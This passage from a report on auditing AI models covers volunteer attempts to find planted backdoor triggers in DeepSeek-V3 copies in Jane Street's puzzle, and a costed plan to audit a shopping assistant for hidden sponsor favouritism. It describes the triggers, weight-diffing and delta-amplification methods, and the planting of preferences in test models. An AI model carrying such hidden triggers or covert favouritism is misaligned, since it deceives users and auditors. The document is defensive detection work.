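The best record of volunteer auditing comes from a puzzle that Jane Street, a trading firm, launched in February 2026. The firm planted hidden behaviours in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and in a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants had to find the input that triggered each behaviour. They could download the weights or use an API that also returned activations.

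About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. Three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody solved the other two. Volunteers can evidently do real white-box work, but a client could not have relied on a typical entrant. The models were also hard to audit. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the behaviours.

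*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) describes six weeks of work on evenings, weekends and early mornings, using thousands of test prompts and rented GPU clusters. Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models, and a reader on the forum agreed. When Jane Street announced the results, Kruger added an update admitting that all three answers were wrong.

One supposed trigger was the line "Current date: October 2025", after which the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times. Kruger had tried other months and years without this effect, so the finding seemed well controlled. But Kruger later concluded that the behaviour was ordinary compliance inherited from the original model. Running the same prompts on unmodified DeepSeek-V3 might have revealed this.

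The real trigger was a grid of full stops and capital Os, the starting position for a simple simulation called the Game of Life. Kruger had compared the model's weights with the original's and found that many of the tokens most strongly associated with the change were full stops and Os. Kruger dismissed them as noise and instead pursued "October", a lead that a panel of five AI models had also recommended.

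*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* is by a self-described beginner, an astrophysicist by training, who succeeded with much the same method. On the last day of the contest, the author compared the weights, noticed the Os and full stops, and gave the list to Google's Gemini, which helped identify the pattern. The author then gave a grid to another of the puzzle models, which only described its shape, and found that small changes in format stopped the behaviour. The two entrants had similar tools and AI help, so their results differed mainly because they pursued different clues and made different comparisons.

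Some volunteers are appropriately cautious. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard repeated each promising test, changing one detail at a time. The best candidate for the second model also worked on the first, so tushard left the puzzle unsolved. An audit lead should value such a volunteer above one who submits three confident answers.

Organised programmes provide supervision. SPAR's *Mentor* describes a remote volunteer programme in which participants spend 5 to 20 hours a week on a three-month project and must submit midterm and final reports. *SPAR Spring 2026* offered more than 130 projects. *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias, 2025) reports that the previous round ended with a showcase of more than 90 projects, including some on mechanistic interpretability. The showcase included only projects that lasted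 until then, so its size is little evidence of how many people dropped out.

Supervision takes a lot of expert time. SPAR mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week, or about 26 to 130 hours over three months. The upper figure is as long as a competent auditor would need to do the shopping-assistant audit. An organisation short of experts therefore shouldn't expect to save much of their time by handing volunteers an entire audit.

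Less formal communities may need even more supervision. EleutherAI ran its first Summer of Open AI Research at short notice and without a budget, partly in response to an influx of volunteers, many with no research experience. It considered the event quite successful. The high completion rate of the part-time Australian course described earlier suggests that structure can keep people involved. Each participant paid a deposit of A$150, refundable on completion. But set exercises with a teaching assistant are easier to complete than an open-ended investigation.

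Volunteers are most useful when an audit needs many different ideas. A public competition to test gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, attracted more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Jurors from frontier labs volunteered to help judge them. An independent audit would need to find its own judges, and spending even 15 minutes on each of 600 submissions would take 150 hours.

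Volunteers can write realistic questions, collect product information, rerun prepared tests and label transcripts. Two people should label each transcript separately so the lead can see where they disagree. Experienced volunteers can also propose hypotheses or try new methods. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that people without accreditation could do technical analysis in limited roles.

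A paid lead should choose the main hypotheses and controls, interpret the interventions, and decide what the report concludes. The lead should also be available to answer the vendor's objections months later, when volunteers may have moved on. Volunteers should disclose their employers and shareholdings, because an anonymous contributor might work for the vendor or one of its rivals.

### The shopping-assistant audit, costed

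In this example, the consumer group's assistant has about 8 billion parameters and is built on a public base model. An auditor with the $300,000 salary assumed earlier costs an employer about $250 an hour, excluding computing costs. A contractor also has to cover unpaid time between jobs, so the budget allows $300 an hour. It allows $450 for a senior auditor.

| Role or item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
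| Senior auditor, who builds the blind test and reviews the plan and report | 60 | $27,000 |
| Competent auditor, who leads the audit | 130 | $39,000 |
| Audit assistant | 50 | $3,000 |
| Consumer group's own staff | 60 | $3,000 |
| Five volunteers | 60 | Unpaid |
| GPU rental and AI agents | | $5,000 |
| Legal check before publication | | $5,000 |
| Contingency, about 15% | | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **360** | **$94,000** |

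The group's staff know which kettles are good and the auditors don't, so the staff can tell whether the assistant recommends the sponsor's kettle on merit. The legal check is worthwhile because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a company might sue over an honest finding that damages its business.

The group is paying for the audit, which removes the vendor's influence, but a campaigning organisation may prefer a scandal to a negative result. Before work starts, the group should write down the questions, the measures and the result that would count as favouritism, and commit to publishing the outcome either way. The lead should have no stake in the vendor, the sponsor, the sponsor's rivals or the maker of the base model.

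#### Testing the team

The senior auditor first tests the team on a planted behaviour. The auditor trains eight copies of the base model on ordinary shopping conversations, which mention an invented brand equally often for every copy. A coin toss for each copy decides whether its conversations also favour that brand, and the strength of the preference varies. The team gets the same access as in the real audit, so it doesn't see the training data.

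*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* shows why the harmless copies matter. Its organisers released seven models, five of them decoys, and tried several published scanners. Every scanner that could run on a language model missed the hidden trigger, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

The organisers also published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the contest began, so they could not change it later. The senior auditor can do the same by publishing a hash of the answer file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. With eight models there are only 256 possible answers, so the team could hash each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the file should also contain a long random string, which the senior auditor reveals afterwards.

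The lead spends about four hours on each copy. To pass, the team has to judge at least seven of the eight copies correctly and name the favoured brand where there is one. A team that guessed would get seven or more right only 3.5% of the time. The test is still rough, because a team that finds only half of such preferences on average would find four out of four about 6% of the time. Real favouritism may also be harder to find than a preference for an invented brand.

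If the team fails, it should change its methods and try a fresh set of copies before auditing the real assistant. Skipping the test would save about $28,000, but finding nothing in the real audit would then be much weaker evidence.

#### Auditing the assistant

The lead has about 100 hours for the audit itself. Volunteers and staff write 1,000 shopping questions, and the assistant runs each in two versions that differ only in which product carries the sponsor's name. If the model recommends the sponsor's product about 20% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the versions is about 3.5 percentage points.

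Meanwhile, the two AI agents suggested earlier, one open-weight and one commercial, look for situations that the questions don't cover. The lead reads every transcript that either agent flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

The lead can then try a method that takes little effort and that entrants used on Jane Street's warm-up model. The lead runs a model with weights B + α(M − B), where B is the base model's weights and M is the assistant's. Setting α above 1 exaggerates whatever the further training changed. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the warm-up model began to produce its hidden output consistently at an α of about 5, and produced gibberish at 10. The shopping assistant might only talk about shopping more insistently, but repeated, heavy praise for one sponsor would be a strong clue.

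Finally, the lead patches and steers the brand features that seem to matter, and does the same for several rival brands. The senior auditor reviews the results before anyone drafts a verdict.

#### If the audit finds nothing

Brundage and colleagues give an example of a negative conclusion at their lowest level, which states how long the evaluators spent and what access they had. The consumer group should do the same and add the result of the blind test. With invented figures, its conclusion might read:

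> The auditors examined the published weights of version 1.4 for 100 hours in March, without access to the training data. Across 1,000 questions, putting the sponsor's name on a product changed how often the model recommended it by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Changing the model's internal representation of the sponsor's brand had no greater effect than doing the same for four rivals. In an earlier blind test, this team judged seven of eight models correctly and missed a weak preference in the other. The auditors think it unlikely that training gave this version a strong, general preference for the sponsor. They cannot rule out a weak preference, one that appears only in situations they did not test, or favouritism caused by instructions in the live service. This conclusion does not apply to later versions.

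The group should avoid shorter claims such as "independently audited and free from bias", which the vendor could print on its website. The group should also publish a hash of the weights it examined, so that anyone can check whether they have the same version. When the vendor releases a new version, an assistant can rerun the 1,000 questions in about a day, and the group can then decide whether to pay for another audit.
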